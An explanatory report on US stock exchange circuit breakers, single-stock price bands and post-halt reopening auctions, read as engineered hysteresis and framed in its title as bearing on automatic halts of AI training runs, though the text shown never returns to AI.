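# Stock exchange circuit breakers and reopening procedures as designed hysteresis, and what they suggest for automatic AI training halts

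## What a trading halt is and what hysteresis means

A trading halt is a temporary stop to the buying and selling of one stock, or of all stocks, on an exchange. Exchanges halt trading for reasons such as pending company news and technical faults. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or limits trading when a price or an index moves by a set amount. The exchange sets in advance how far the price must move, how long the halt lasts and how trading restarts, so that nobody has to decide these things during a panic.

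Engineers say a system has hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as its present input, so switching it back takes more than undoing what caused the switch. Exchanges do not describe their rules this way, and reading circuit breakers as hysteresis is an interpretation. The question of how to switch back also arises in AI training, because a developer can stop a training run by decision or by an automatic rule, and a rule that stops a run also needs a rule for restarting it.

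### Continuous trading, liquidity and auctions

For most of the day, stocks trade continuously. Traders send in orders whenever they like, and the exchange keeps the unfilled ones in an electronic order book. A buy order normally states the highest price the trader will pay, and a sell order the lowest price the trader will accept. When a new order matches one already in the book, the exchange executes the trade immediately. A trader who wants to trade right away can leave out the price and accept the best prices available in the book.

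Suppose the order book for a stock holds buy orders for 300 shares at $49.98, 500 shares at $49.95 and 1,000 shares at $49.90. Someone sells 1,000 shares without naming a price. The first 300 sell at $49.98, the next 500 at $49.95 and the last 200 at $49.90, so the sale pushes the price down by eight cents. If the buyers at $49.95 and $49.90 had withdrawn their orders before the sale, and the next buyer had offered $45, the same sale would have pushed the price down by about 10%.

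Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb such an order without a large change in price. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same stock throughout the day. They earn the small difference between their two prices, but risk the price moving against them while they hold the stock. When that risk grows, they can offer worse prices or smaller amounts, so liquidity tends to shrink when sellers most need it.

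In an auction, the exchange instead gathers orders for a while without executing any, then picks one price, usually the one at which the most shares can trade, and carries out all the matching trades at that price. For example, three buyers might want 300 shares at up to $51, 200 at up to $50 and 400 at up to $49, while three sellers offer 200 shares at $48 or more, 300 at $50 or more and 400 at $52 or more.

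| Auction price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $50 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $51 | 300 | 500 | 300 |

The auction price is $50, and everyone who trades gets it. In continuous trading, the same six orders could have produced several different prices, depending on which arrived first. An auction is slower, but it brings together buyers and sellers who would otherwise have missed each other, so exchanges commonly use one to restart trading in a stock after a halt.

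### The crash of October 1987 and the first circuit breakers

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. On the two worst days of the 1929 crash it fell by 12.8% and 11.7%. President Reagan gave a commission under Nicholas Brady 60 days to find out what had happened, and in January 1988 it delivered its report, known as the Brady Report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

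The commission traced the first losses, in the middle of the previous week, to a bad trade deficit figure and to proposed tax legislation that hurt the shares of takeover candidates. Mechanical selling then drove prices down further. Some large institutions used a strategy called portfolio insurance, selling as prices fell to limit their losses, whatever price they got. They sold both stocks and stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index. Other investors expected this selling and tried to get out first. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in the futures market. Over the four trading days ending on the 19th, only about 3% of all US shares changed hands, yet the total value of US stocks fell by almost $1 trillion.

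Market makers could not keep price changes smooth against selling on this scale. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms judged the performance of some of them poor by any standard, but it also thought that no realistic amount of capital could have absorbed the selling. It diagnosed an "illusion of liquidity". Portfolio insurers had adopted a strategy that would work only if they could sell huge amounts quickly. Each had assumed that there would be enough buyers, which was true for one such seller on an ordinary day but not for all of them at once.

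The commission therefore argued for circuit breakers. A pause would give firms time to settle their debts and check that everyone was solvent. It would also give investors time to think, and let exchanges publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which might attract buyers looking for a bargain. A known limit on trading would also make institutions less likely to believe that they could always sell. The commission acknowledged that halts could interfere with hedging and lock investors into positions they wanted to leave, but it replied that halts had happened anyway. The New York Stock Exchange's automated order system had clogged, communication lines had jammed, and exchanges had stopped trading in individual stocks, options and futures without a common plan. The commission saw the choice as one between planned and unplanned stops. That is a strong argument for having some rule,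 but it gives little guidance on where to set the trigger or how long a stop should last.

The government took up the proposal quickly. Gould (1988), testifying in June for an official working group on financial markets, listed coordinated circuit breakers among the measures meant to reduce the danger that another severe fall would pose to the financial system. In October 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the first rules on a trial basis. A 250-point fall in the Dow from the previous day's close would stop trading for one hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (1996), those triggers equalled about 12% and 19% of the index when they took effect. Today's triggers are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader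 index.

The official texts give these rules two aims. The first, stated in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current version permanent, is to give markets and their participants time to assess market conditions and systemic stress. The second, stated in the 1996 order, is to help buyers and sellers reach a new balance in a more orderly way.

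The second aim limits the first. The clearest statement of it is in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, in which a US exchange proposed new triggers in September 2011. The exchange wrote that circuit breakers "were not intended to prevent markets from adjusting to new price levels" and compared them to a speed bump. If investors still think after the pause that stocks are worth 10% less than yesterday, the rule should let prices fall that far. Keeping the market shut until prices recovered would defeat this second aim, even though it would satisfy the first.

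Some people doubted that the benefit of a halt was worth the interruption. In two of the four letters that the SEC received in May 1996 on the New York Stock Exchange's proposal to shorten the halts, commenters questioned whether the exchange should halt trading at all.

### Hysteresis: two thresholds instead of one

A household thermostat shows how hysteresis works. If a thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20 degrees and off whenever it is above, small temperature changes around 20 degrees can switch the heating on and off many times an hour. A thermostat with hysteresis turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Between those temperatures, it leaves the heating as it was, whether on or off.

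To write this as a rule, let *x* be the temperature, let state 1 mean that the heating is on and state 0 that it is off, and choose two thresholds *a* and *b*, with *b* greater than *a*. Then:

- when *x* falls to *a* or lower, the state becomes 1;
- when *x* rises to *b* or higher, the state becomes 0;
- while *x* lies between *a* and *b*, the state stays what it was.

The third line makes the heating's state depend on its history. If you know only that the room is at 20 degrees, you can't tell whether the heating is on. You also need to know which threshold the temperature touched last or, if it has touched neither, which state the system started in. Mathematicians call such a switch a non-ideal relay. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Non-ideal relay* describes the reverse arrangement, in which state 1 begins at the upper threshold and ends at the lower one. A refrigerator works this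 way because its compressor, the pump that drives the cooling, has to start when the inside gets too warm. The compressors simulated in *A Synthetic Multivariate Refrigerator Time-Series Dataset for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) also keep their previous state between the two limits, so that small temperature changes do not cause frequent switching.

Hysteresis differs from delay, although the word comes from the Greek for lag. The engineer Dennis Bernstein, answering a reader in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), calls it a misnomer. His test is to change the input more and more slowly. The effect of an ordinary delay shrinks to nothing because the system has time to catch up, but hysteresis remains. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room has warmed from 19 and off if it has cooled from 21, however slowly the temperature changed. This happens because the system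 has two stable states for the same input, and the direction of approach determines which one it settles in.

The gap between the thresholds also delays the next switch, since the temperature has to cross the whole gap first. If *x* can change by at most *v* degrees a minute, at least (*b* − *a*)/*v* minutes must pass between switches. *Fast and Reliable Primary Frequency Reserves From Refrigerators with Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Vrettos, Ziras and Andersson, 2016) reports that, on average, the inside of a household refrigerator warms by about 0.0009 degrees a second with the compressor off and cools by about 0.0026 degrees a second with it on. At those rates, a gap of two degrees keeps the compressor off for around 37 minutes and then on for around 13.

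This protection depends on the input moving gradually, as room temperature does, but a stock price can jump. If a price can fall 10% and recover within seconds, it can cross a gap of several per cent just as fast, so the two thresholds don't guarantee any minimum time.

### A minimum time in each state

The other way to prevent flicker is to make the system stay in its new state for a fixed time after each switch, whatever the input does.

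Refrigeration equipment commonly has such a timer in addition to its two temperature limits. Vrettos and colleagues describe minimum on and off times that protect the compressor from frequent switching, which lowers its efficiency and may shorten its life. Johnson Controls' manual page *Anti short cycle delay* recommends a minimum off time so that the pressure in the system can equalise before the compressor restarts. During that time, the delay overrides any demand for cooling. Trane's *Symbio Compressor Minimum Runtime* gives a minimum of three minutes on and three minutes off for larger cooling units, but protective functions and commands for immediate shutdown can cut the timer short.

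A timer alone is not hysteresis by Bernstein's strict test. If the temperature drifts slowly enough, the three minutes make no difference, and the state depends only on the present reading. This report uses a broader definition that includes timers, because during those three minutes the state depends on when the last switch happened. The broader definition is more useful for markets, whose rules rely heavily on fixed times.

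*Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares thresholds and timers for a controller that switches between several modes of operation. Thresholds ensure that the right mode is active in each range of the output, but they can still allow frequent switching. A timer prevents that, but the output can drift into a range where the active mode is wrong and stay there until the time is up. Industrial cold stores have the timer's problem on a small scale. In *Holding the Cold* (2026), a compressor that has started must run for a minimum time, and at full power it typically removes more heat than the building needs.

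In *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time*, Cinto, Vallarella and colleagues (2026) analyze systems in which no single mode holds the state at the desired point, so staying exactly there would take infinitely fast switching. They consider two remedies, one that blocks switching when the state is already close to the target and one that imposes a minimum time between switches. With either remedy, the system settles in a region around the target rather than at it, and the guaranteed region grows as the minimum time gets longer. A designer can choose the balance between slower switching and tighter control but can't avoid the tradeoff.

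### Whipsaw and the closure that never ends

A halt rule can fail in two opposite ways. One is whipsaw, or rapid switching between two states, such as halted and trading. If trading resumes as soon as the trigger condition lapses, and the same trigger can fire again immediately, a volatile market can close and reopen repeatedly. Traders then have neither a usable market nor enough time to assess anything.

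The other failure is a closure that never ends. A thermostat has this fault if its upper threshold is higher than any temperature the heater can reach, because the heating then never goes off. Markets are more prone to it because a closed market has no trades and so produces no new prices of its own, whereas a room has a temperature whether or not the heating is on. If the exchange allowed reopening only after the price had recovered to some level *b*, it could wait indefinitely, since the price can't recover without trading. Investors who need cash couldn't sell in the meantime.

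Longer halts and wider gaps reduce the risk of whipsaw, but they also keep investors locked in for longer. A fixed minimum halt time prevents whipsaw only until it expires. It also sets no maximum, so the exchange could stay closed indefinitely unless something else obliges it to reopen.

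## The market-wide halt: triggers, fixed durations and single use

A market-wide halt stops trading in all US stocks and stock options when the S&P 500 falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. The exchanges wait for a fixed time and then reopen at whatever prices buyers and sellers will accept. Trading can restart without any recovery in prices, because the rule has no second price threshold.

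The rule has three levels. Times are New York times, and the regular trading day runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

| Level | Fall from previous close | Length of halt | When it applies | Uses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | One |
| 2 | 13% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | One |
| 3 | 20% | Rest of the day | Any time in the trading day | One, since it ends the day |

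A rise in the index never triggers a market-wide halt. The 15 minutes are a minimum, because the first reopening auctions can happen at that point but an auction that needs human judgement may happen later, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

### A worked example: 12 March 2020

The price from which a rule measures a permitted move is its reference price. Here it is the closing value of the S&P 500 on the previous trading day. Every morning, a data processor that serves all the exchanges takes 7%, 13% and 20% off that value and sends out the results. On 11 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the index closed at 2,741.38, so the triggers for 12 March were:

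- Level 1: 2,741.38 × 0.93 = 2,549.48
- Level 2: 2,741.38 × 0.87 = 2,385.00
- Level 3: 2,741.38 × 0.80 = 2,193.10

The exchanges later studied that month's halts with advisers from trading and investment firms. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives 9:35:44 a.m. as the time the index crossed the Level 1 trigger and 9:50:44 as the start of the reopening auctions. Later in the day the index fell as low as 9.58% below the previous close, to about 2,479. This was far below the Level 1 trigger, but Level 1 had already fired and could not halt trading again that day. The next trigger was another 94 points down, at 2,385.00, so trading continued until the normal close, when the index was down 9.5% on the day.

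A trigger re-arms when it becomes able to fire again. Levels 1 and 2 re-arm on the next trading day, when the exchanges also have a new close to measure from. After the fall of 12 March, the index had to drop to roughly 2,307 on 13 March to reach Level 1 again. Because the rule measures each day's fall separately, a slower decline can continue without triggering a halt. Three successive daily falls of 6.9% would take about 19% off the index without triggering one.

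During the day, the data processor receives a new index value every second. When the value reaches a trigger, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each stock's main exchange sends out a halt message for it. In March 2020 these messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 series of options. But the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came through after the four halts began. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which trades futures on the index, did not receive the messages. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later.

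On the exchanges run by Cboe, the 15-minute timer runs in full even if a stock's main exchange sends a message to resume early. Cboe holds the message until the 15 minutes are up, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*, a guide for users of the shared market data.

### The reasons for the levels and times

The exchanges proposed the present rule in September 2011, and the SEC (2011) published their proposal and reasons. At the time, the first trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, prices had fallen by about 9% and rebounded within minutes, and the exchanges concluded that 10% might be too high. They wanted a lower figure that would still mark a serious decline. Falls of 7% remain rare. The MWCB Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell that far below the previous close, including the four halt days of March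 2020.

The exchanges lowered the triggers so that trading would halt in more of the serious declines, and at the same time shortened the halts to limit the disruption. They also argued that traders need less time to assess the situation now that information travels in microseconds. They chose fifteen minutes by judging the right balance, not by measuring how long traders need. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the figure in 2021 and kept it, partly because the CME had just changed its own timing. Since October 2020, trading in S&P 500 futures has resumed five minutes before the stock halt ends, which gives investors a futures price to refer to before stocks reopen.

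The 3:25 p.m. cut-off protects the closing auction, which sets the day's official closing prices. In 2011 the exchanges started publishing the imbalance of closing orders at 3:45 p.m. each day, and restricted entering or cancelling those orders after that time. A halt that starts just before 3:25 ends just before 3:40, so stocks have about five minutes to reopen before the restrictions begin. An official advisory committee had suggested allowing halts until 3:30, which would have left no gap. The drawback of the cut-off is that a 15% fall at 3:30 p.m. does not stop trading. In 2011 the SEC asked for comments on whether the rule should cover a sudden late fall of less than 20%, but the version it approved in 2012 does not.

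Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, which prevents repeated halts when the index moves back and forth across a threshold. Suppose the index reopens 6.8% down and then falls to 7.1% down. If Level 1 could trigger again, the market would close for another 15 minutes, and halts could take up most of a volatile afternoon. Under the actual rule, trading continues until the index is 13% down. The two lower levels can therefore impose at most two halts a day, lasting at least 30 minutes in total if both occur. The drawback is that Level 1 gives no further protection that day once it has triggered, even if an unrelated shock hits the market an hour later.

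Level 3 rests on the least evidence, because the S&P 500 has not fallen 20% in a day since the rule took effect. When the SEC made the rule permanent in 2022, it acknowledged it had no data on how markets would respond. It reasoned that any event that could cause such a fall would force investors to rethink their trading strategies, and that they would need the rest of the day to do so.

The start time of 9:30 a.m. became controversial in March 2020, when three of the four halts came within the first six minutes of trading. Some members of an industry task force wondered whether it made sense to halt a market that had barely opened. They considered three alternatives:

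- starting the rule at 9:45 a.m.;
- setting a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes;
- treating the futures price as proof that the market had already fallen 7%, and halting only at 13%.

The task force rejected all three because the first minutes are often the most volatile of the day and serious news could break at 9:29. It also valued a rule that traders already knew, and had seen no harm from the early halts that would justify a more complicated one.

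### Why the trigger is an index

Until 2012 the rule used the Dow. The exchanges switched to the S&P 500 because its 500 stocks represent the whole market better than the Dow's 30. Two of the most heavily traded products in US finance, the E-mini futures contract and the SPY fund, are also based on the S&P 500. Both follow the index closely and have their own prices, so either could serve as the trigger instead.

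The MWCB Working Group considered both, along with several other indices, and decided against using anything that people can trade. A large order can briefly push the price of a single product away from the value of the stocks behind it. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders drove SPY up 3.7%, from about $365 to $378.46, and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A fall of the same size would have been more than half the decline needed for a Level 1 halt. An error would have to affect the prices of many stocks at once to move the index by that much.

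Traded products also have their own price limits. In March 2020 the E-mini could fall no more than 5% overnight. It reached that limit before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March, and no one could then tell from its price whether investors expected stocks to open down 6% or 10%. A 7% trigger tied to the E-mini could not be reached while the contract was held at 5%. The CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7%.

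An index can also become stale, because exchanges pause single stocks whose prices move too fast, and a paused stock's price stops updating. In 2011 the SEC asked whether many such pauses at once could make the index stale and delay a market-wide halt. That did not happen in March 2020, when no more than three S&P 500 stocks had paused before any of the halts, but the MWCB Working Group did not rule it out for a future crash. The group also saw this risk as a reason to avoid broader indices, which include more of the small stocks that are likely to pause.

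The other weakness is that the index depends on one private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, and no regulator oversees its calculation. The company runs the calculation separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London and compares the results. The MWCB Working Group still called the index a single point of failure, because one firm controls all three sites. The company replied that it intended to have an independent organisation calculate the index as well.

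### How fixed points went out of date

The first rule, in 1988, set its triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow. Those falls once equaled 12% and 19% of the index, but the percentages shrank as stock prices rose. By July 1996 they were 4.5% and 7%. Late that year, a fall of 4.1% would have closed the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*.

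The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator, recommended the original triggers in May 1988. According to a later report by its staff (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998), the group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near 12% and 20% of the Dow. But the exchanges did not change them until January 1997, after repeated urging from the SEC. The new triggers were 350 and 550 points, or about 5.4% and 8.5% of the Dow at the time. Six months earlier, the exchanges had also cut the halts to 30 minutes and one hour, reasoning that better technology let them handle large order imbalances faster.

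### 27 October 1997

The rule first stopped the market on Monday 27 October 1997, after a sharp fall in Asian markets. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) reconstructs the day from trading records and draws on interviews with traders at the twelve most active brokerage firms and the three most active groups of mutual funds.

At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger, then recovered about 70 points. At 2:36 it reached the trigger, 350 points (4.54%) below Friday's close, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. The Dow then fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second trigger at 3:30. That trigger required a one-hour halt, but only half an hour of the trading day remained, so the market stayed closed until the next morning. The Dow finished down 554 points, or 7.18%. On Tuesday it fell further at first, then rallied and closed up 4.71%.

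The first halt did little good or harm. A pause gives people time to solve problems, but they had few to solve during this one. No firm reported a shortage of cash or capital that it needed time to fix, and most just waited for the half hour to pass. The New York Stock Exchange published price indications for only a few stocks, because few had sizeable order imbalances. All the firms interviewed thought the trigger was too low, and the Dow had fallen that far in a day on 11 earlier occasions since 1945.

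The second halt was worse because it was meant to be temporary but closed the market for the day. Traders could see it coming, and prices may have fallen faster just before it because people rushed to sell in time, a possibility known as the magnet effect. One firm lost more than $1 million because it could not close out an options position before the end of the day. The SEC's staff thought such losses could have been severe on a day when many options expire. Firms were also unsure what to do with customers' unfilled orders, and most carried them out the next morning. The staff then issued guidance telling brokers to hold such orders for the next reopening unless the customer said otherwise.

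The President's Working Group on Financial Markets agreed that neither halt had been necessary. Its members thought markets work best without artificial constraints, and that trading should be halted only in a decline of historic size, when the alternative may be unplanned halts like those of 1987. By that standard, the 1997 rule failed, although it had worked as written.

### From 1998 to the present levels

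In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the fixed point triggers, which became smaller relative to the market as it rose, with falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. They also varied the halts by time of day so that a 10% fall could no longer close the market early. A 10% fall before 2 p.m. stopped trading for an hour, one between 2 and 2:30 p.m. stopped it for half an hour, and a later one did not stop it.

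| Rule from | First trigger | First halt | Second trigger | Second halt | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 Dow points (12%) | 1 hour | 400 Dow points (19%) | 2 hours | None |
| 1996 | 250 Dow points (4.5%) | 30 minutes | 400 Dow points (7%) | 1 hour | None |
| 1997 | 350 Dow points (5.4%) | 30 minutes | 550 Dow points (8.5%) | 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | 10% of the Dow | 1 hour, or 30 minutes from 2 p.m. | 20% of the Dow | 2 hours, 1 hour from 1 p.m., rest of day from 2 p.m. | 30%, rest of day |
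| 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes | 13% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes | 20%, rest of day |

The halts became shorter in 1996, but the 1998 rule brought back the one-hour and two-hour halts for falls early in the day. The 2012 change, described in a 2011 SEC release, cut halts of 30, 60 or 120 minutes to 15 minutes.

The 1998 rule kept part of the old problem, because the exchanges converted the percentages into points only once a quarter, using the average close of the month before. If the Dow averaged 10,000 in that month, the 10% trigger was 1,000 points for the whole quarter. If the Dow then slid to 8,000, it took a one-day fall of 12.5% to reach the trigger, so the rule became less sensitive as the market weakened. Daily recalculation, introduced in 2012, removed this lag.

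The flash crash exposed two other gaps. The Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% trigger. The fall also came between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., after the 2:30 cut-off, so even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. The 2012 rule lowered the trigger and moved the cut-off to 3:25. The shorter halts made the later cut-off possible, because a halt of 30 minutes or an hour would have run into the close.

According to the MWCB Working Group, the triggers seemed too high at first, too low in 1997 and too high again in 2010, and in 2012 the industry in effect chose levels in between. The group accepted that nobody can set such levels precisely. The evidence for the 2012 choice was thin, since it came mainly from one day when the rule fired too early and another when it did not fire. An advisory subcommittee suggested in 2016 that the first trigger should go back to 10%, but the group found no support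 for this in the events of 2020.

Today's first trigger is slightly below the 7.18% fall that regulators in 1998 thought too small to justify closing the market. The length of the halt helps reconcile the two positions. In 1997 a fall of about 7% ended the trading day, whereas now it stops trading for 15 minutes. A false alarm does less damage when the stop is short and certain to end, so the exchanges can use a more sensitive trigger.

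### Tests and reviews since 2022

The SEC approved the 1988, 1998 and 2012 rules as trials and made the present version permanent in March 2022. The New York Stock Exchange's first proposal for permanent rules required neither ongoing review of whether the design was still suitable nor the exchange's participation in tests of the system. The SEC opened formal proceedings over these omissions in September 2021, and the exchange amended its proposal in February 2022.

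Under the permanent rule, the exchange must take part in every industry-wide test. The trading firms that matter most to the system must join at least one test a year. Each confirms that it can receive, or has tried to receive, the messages that halt and restart trading, and that it can send orders as usual after a halt. A firm that cannot process a message must tell the exchange which one and, if it knows, why.

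These tests are useful because some parts of the rule may go unused for decades. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges found that they had different plans for opening on the morning after a Level 3 halt. They also found that one of the shared data systems would have rejected the main exchanges' closing prices on the day of the halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the first halts since 1997.

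The other duties concern the design. After any market-wide halt, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis with recommendations within six months. They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5%, and whenever an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt. A review leads to a report only if the exchanges want to change something. The 5% condition matters because it covers near misses such as the flash crash, which didn't trigger a halt but was as informative about the old rule as the halts of 1997.

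These duties also address a problem from 1988 to 1997, when the triggers drifted because no fixed event forced anyone to reset them. The triggers are now percentages, and their levels are recalculated daily, so most of the adjustment is automatic. The reviews are for changes that recalculation does not account for, such as faster trading or new kinds of funds.

The levels, durations and cut-off in the NYSE guide of August 2024 are the same as those of 2022. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes work on common standards for a different type of halt, which exchanges impose for regulatory reasons or technical faults and over which they will keep some discretion. MIAX's *SR PEARL 2026 27 Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026), a filing by a smaller exchange group, moves the existing text on market-wide halts into a separate rule. The four halts of March 2020 are the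 only ones under the present levels that appear in any of these documents.

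## Price bands and five-minute pauses in single stocks

A single stock can collapse without moving the S&P 500 enough to trigger a market-wide halt. US exchanges handle this through Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), a joint plan that covers nearly every listed stock and fund. It keeps each stock's trades inside a moving price band. If orders stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for at least five minutes.

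### The crash of 6 May 2010

The exchanges designed the plan after the flash crash. That afternoon, a steep fall in stock index futures pulled stock prices down with it, and many trading firms switched off their systems because prices were moving too fast to trust. The order books of some stocks nearly emptied, leaving placeholder orders, some at one cent, that market makers had entered only to meet their duty to quote a price. Anyone who sold without naming a price then could have their order filled at one of those prices. Regulators later counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled such trades after the close.

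The futures market had a faster safeguard, which automatically paused E-mini futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Stop orders turn into sales when the price falls to a set level, and those sales can trigger more stop orders. The safeguard is meant to interrupt that chain. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it suggests that a short pause can be useful. Many single stocks were still falling then, and no common rule covered them.

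The exchanges introduced a single-stock circuit breaker in June 2010. If an S&P 500 stock moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. They later extended the rule to other stocks, with wider thresholds for some. The rule's weakness was that a trade triggered the pause, so somebody had already traded at the bad price by the time it began. A single mistaken order could also stop trading in a healthy company.

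The exchanges proposed Limit Up-Limit Down in April 2011 and began to use it in April 2013. They now refuse trades outside the price band, which should prevent bad trades, and they normally pause a stock only if the pressure on its price lasts. The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019.

### How the bands move

The current rules are in the plan text attached to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The daytime bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. A data processor calculates them for each stock from a reference price, which is the average price of the stock's trades over the last five minutes. Trades count equally regardless of size. If the stock hasn't traded in that time, the previous reference price remains in effect.

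The processor recalculates this average continuously but changes the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the current reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds. Without these conditions, the bands would shift by a few cents with almost every trade.

With *R* for the reference price and *p* for the permitted percentage, the bands are:

- lower band = *R* × (1 − *p*)
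- upper band = *R* × (1 + *p*)

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its closing price the day before. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, together with the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
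| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

From 3:35 p.m. until the close, the percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less. Leveraged funds aim to multiply the daily move of an index, and their bands are multiplied by the same factor. A fund that aims to triple the daily move and trades above $3 therefore has a band of 30% on each side.

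Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a stock can move, not how far. If a Tier 1 stock falls steadily, with trades spread evenly over time, the five-minute average lags the price by two and a half minutes of decline. At 1% a minute the lag is about 2.5%, so the price stays well inside a 5% band and can fall all morning without a pause. At a little over 2% a minute, the price reaches the band. The actual limit is somewhat lower because the reference price moves in steps and is often slightly out of date. The market-wide rule uses a reference price fixed for the day, so a slow fall within one day triggers it as reliably as a fast one.

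### Fifteen seconds at the band

A stock enters a limit state when the lowest price any seller is asking equals the lower band, or when the highest price any buyer is offering equals the upper band. At the lower band, this means someone is willing to sell at the lowest permitted price and buyers have not yet taken all the shares on offer. During a limit state, the processor freezes the bands, and trading can continue only at prices within them.

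For example, a Tier 1 stock's reference price becomes $50.00 at 11:02:00. Its bands are $47.50 and $52.50, and the 30-second rule keeps them there until at least 11:02:30. A large seller then fills one buy order after another. At 11:02:10 the lowest remaining offer is 400 shares at $47.50, which equals the lower band, so the limit state begins. The best buy order is at $47.30, which the exchanges may display but not execute because it is below the band.

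In the first version, the price recovers. At 11:02:19 a buyer takes all 400 shares at $47.50, and the limit state ends after nine seconds. The processor immediately sets a new reference price that includes the trades made during the fall. If the last five minutes held 60 trades at an average of $50.00 and 40 at an average of $48.50, the new reference price is $49.40 and the bands are $46.93 and $51.87. The stock never stopped trading, and it can now fall slightly further before reaching the lower band.

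In the second version, buyers take only 300 of the 400 shares. The limit state ends early only if buyers take, or sellers withdraw, every share on offer at the band, so the remaining 100 keep it going. At 11:02:25 the stock's main exchange declares a trading pause, and trading in the stock stops everywhere. Traders can still enter and cancel orders. At 11:07:25 the main exchange tries to restart trading with an auction, which may set a price outside the old bands. If the auction price is $46.00, that becomes the next reference price, with bands at $43.70 and $48.30.

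The two versions show how the rule treats short and lasting moves differently. A mistaken order or a brief absence of buyers can push the price to the band, but anyone who notices the bargain can end the limit state within seconds by buying. After bad news, buyers do not want the stock at $47.50, and waiting would only hold the price at a level where few will trade. The pause and auction let it move to $46.00. The exchanges explain in the plan that the bands stop erratic trades, while the pauses "accommodate more fundamental price moves".

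A pause lasts at least five minutes and normally ends only when the main exchange reports a reopening price. The exchanges revised the reopening procedure (Amendment 12) after a morning of repeated pauses on 24 August 2015. If a technical fault prevents the main exchange from reopening the stock, other exchanges can resume trading once the processor has published new bands, at the earliest ten minutes after the pause began. The last band that the stock touched then serves as the reference price, and for the first 30 seconds the permitted percentage is three times the usual one. In the last ten minutes of the day, the main exchange skips the reopening and holds the closing auction instead.

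A stock is in a straddle state when the best buy order is below the lower band but the lowest offer is still inside the bands, or the reverse at the upper band. The 15-second clock does not run in this state, but the main exchange may choose to declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. This is the only part of the daytime rule where people decide whether trading stops.

### How often stocks reach the bands

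In 2025, stocks and funds entered 97,195 limit states, and there were 10,763 trading pauses, according to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the exchanges' LULD Plan Operating Committee.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +17.7% |

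On these figures, about eight in nine limit states end without a pause, so the 15-second wait prevents many pauses. That share probably overstates how many separate price moves end without one, because a stock in a long fall can enter a limit state, leave it, and enter another a minute later at a lower band, and the committee counts each one. The figures also do not show how many limit states began with an error and how many with real selling.

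Pauses are concentrated in smaller companies. Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more make up 41% of the securities covered but about 65% of the pauses. The roughly 1,000 Tier 1 companies together average less than one pause a day. The first 15 minutes of trading, less than 4% of the day, account for 17% of all pauses. Few orders are in the book then, and traders are still working out how overnight news should affect prices.

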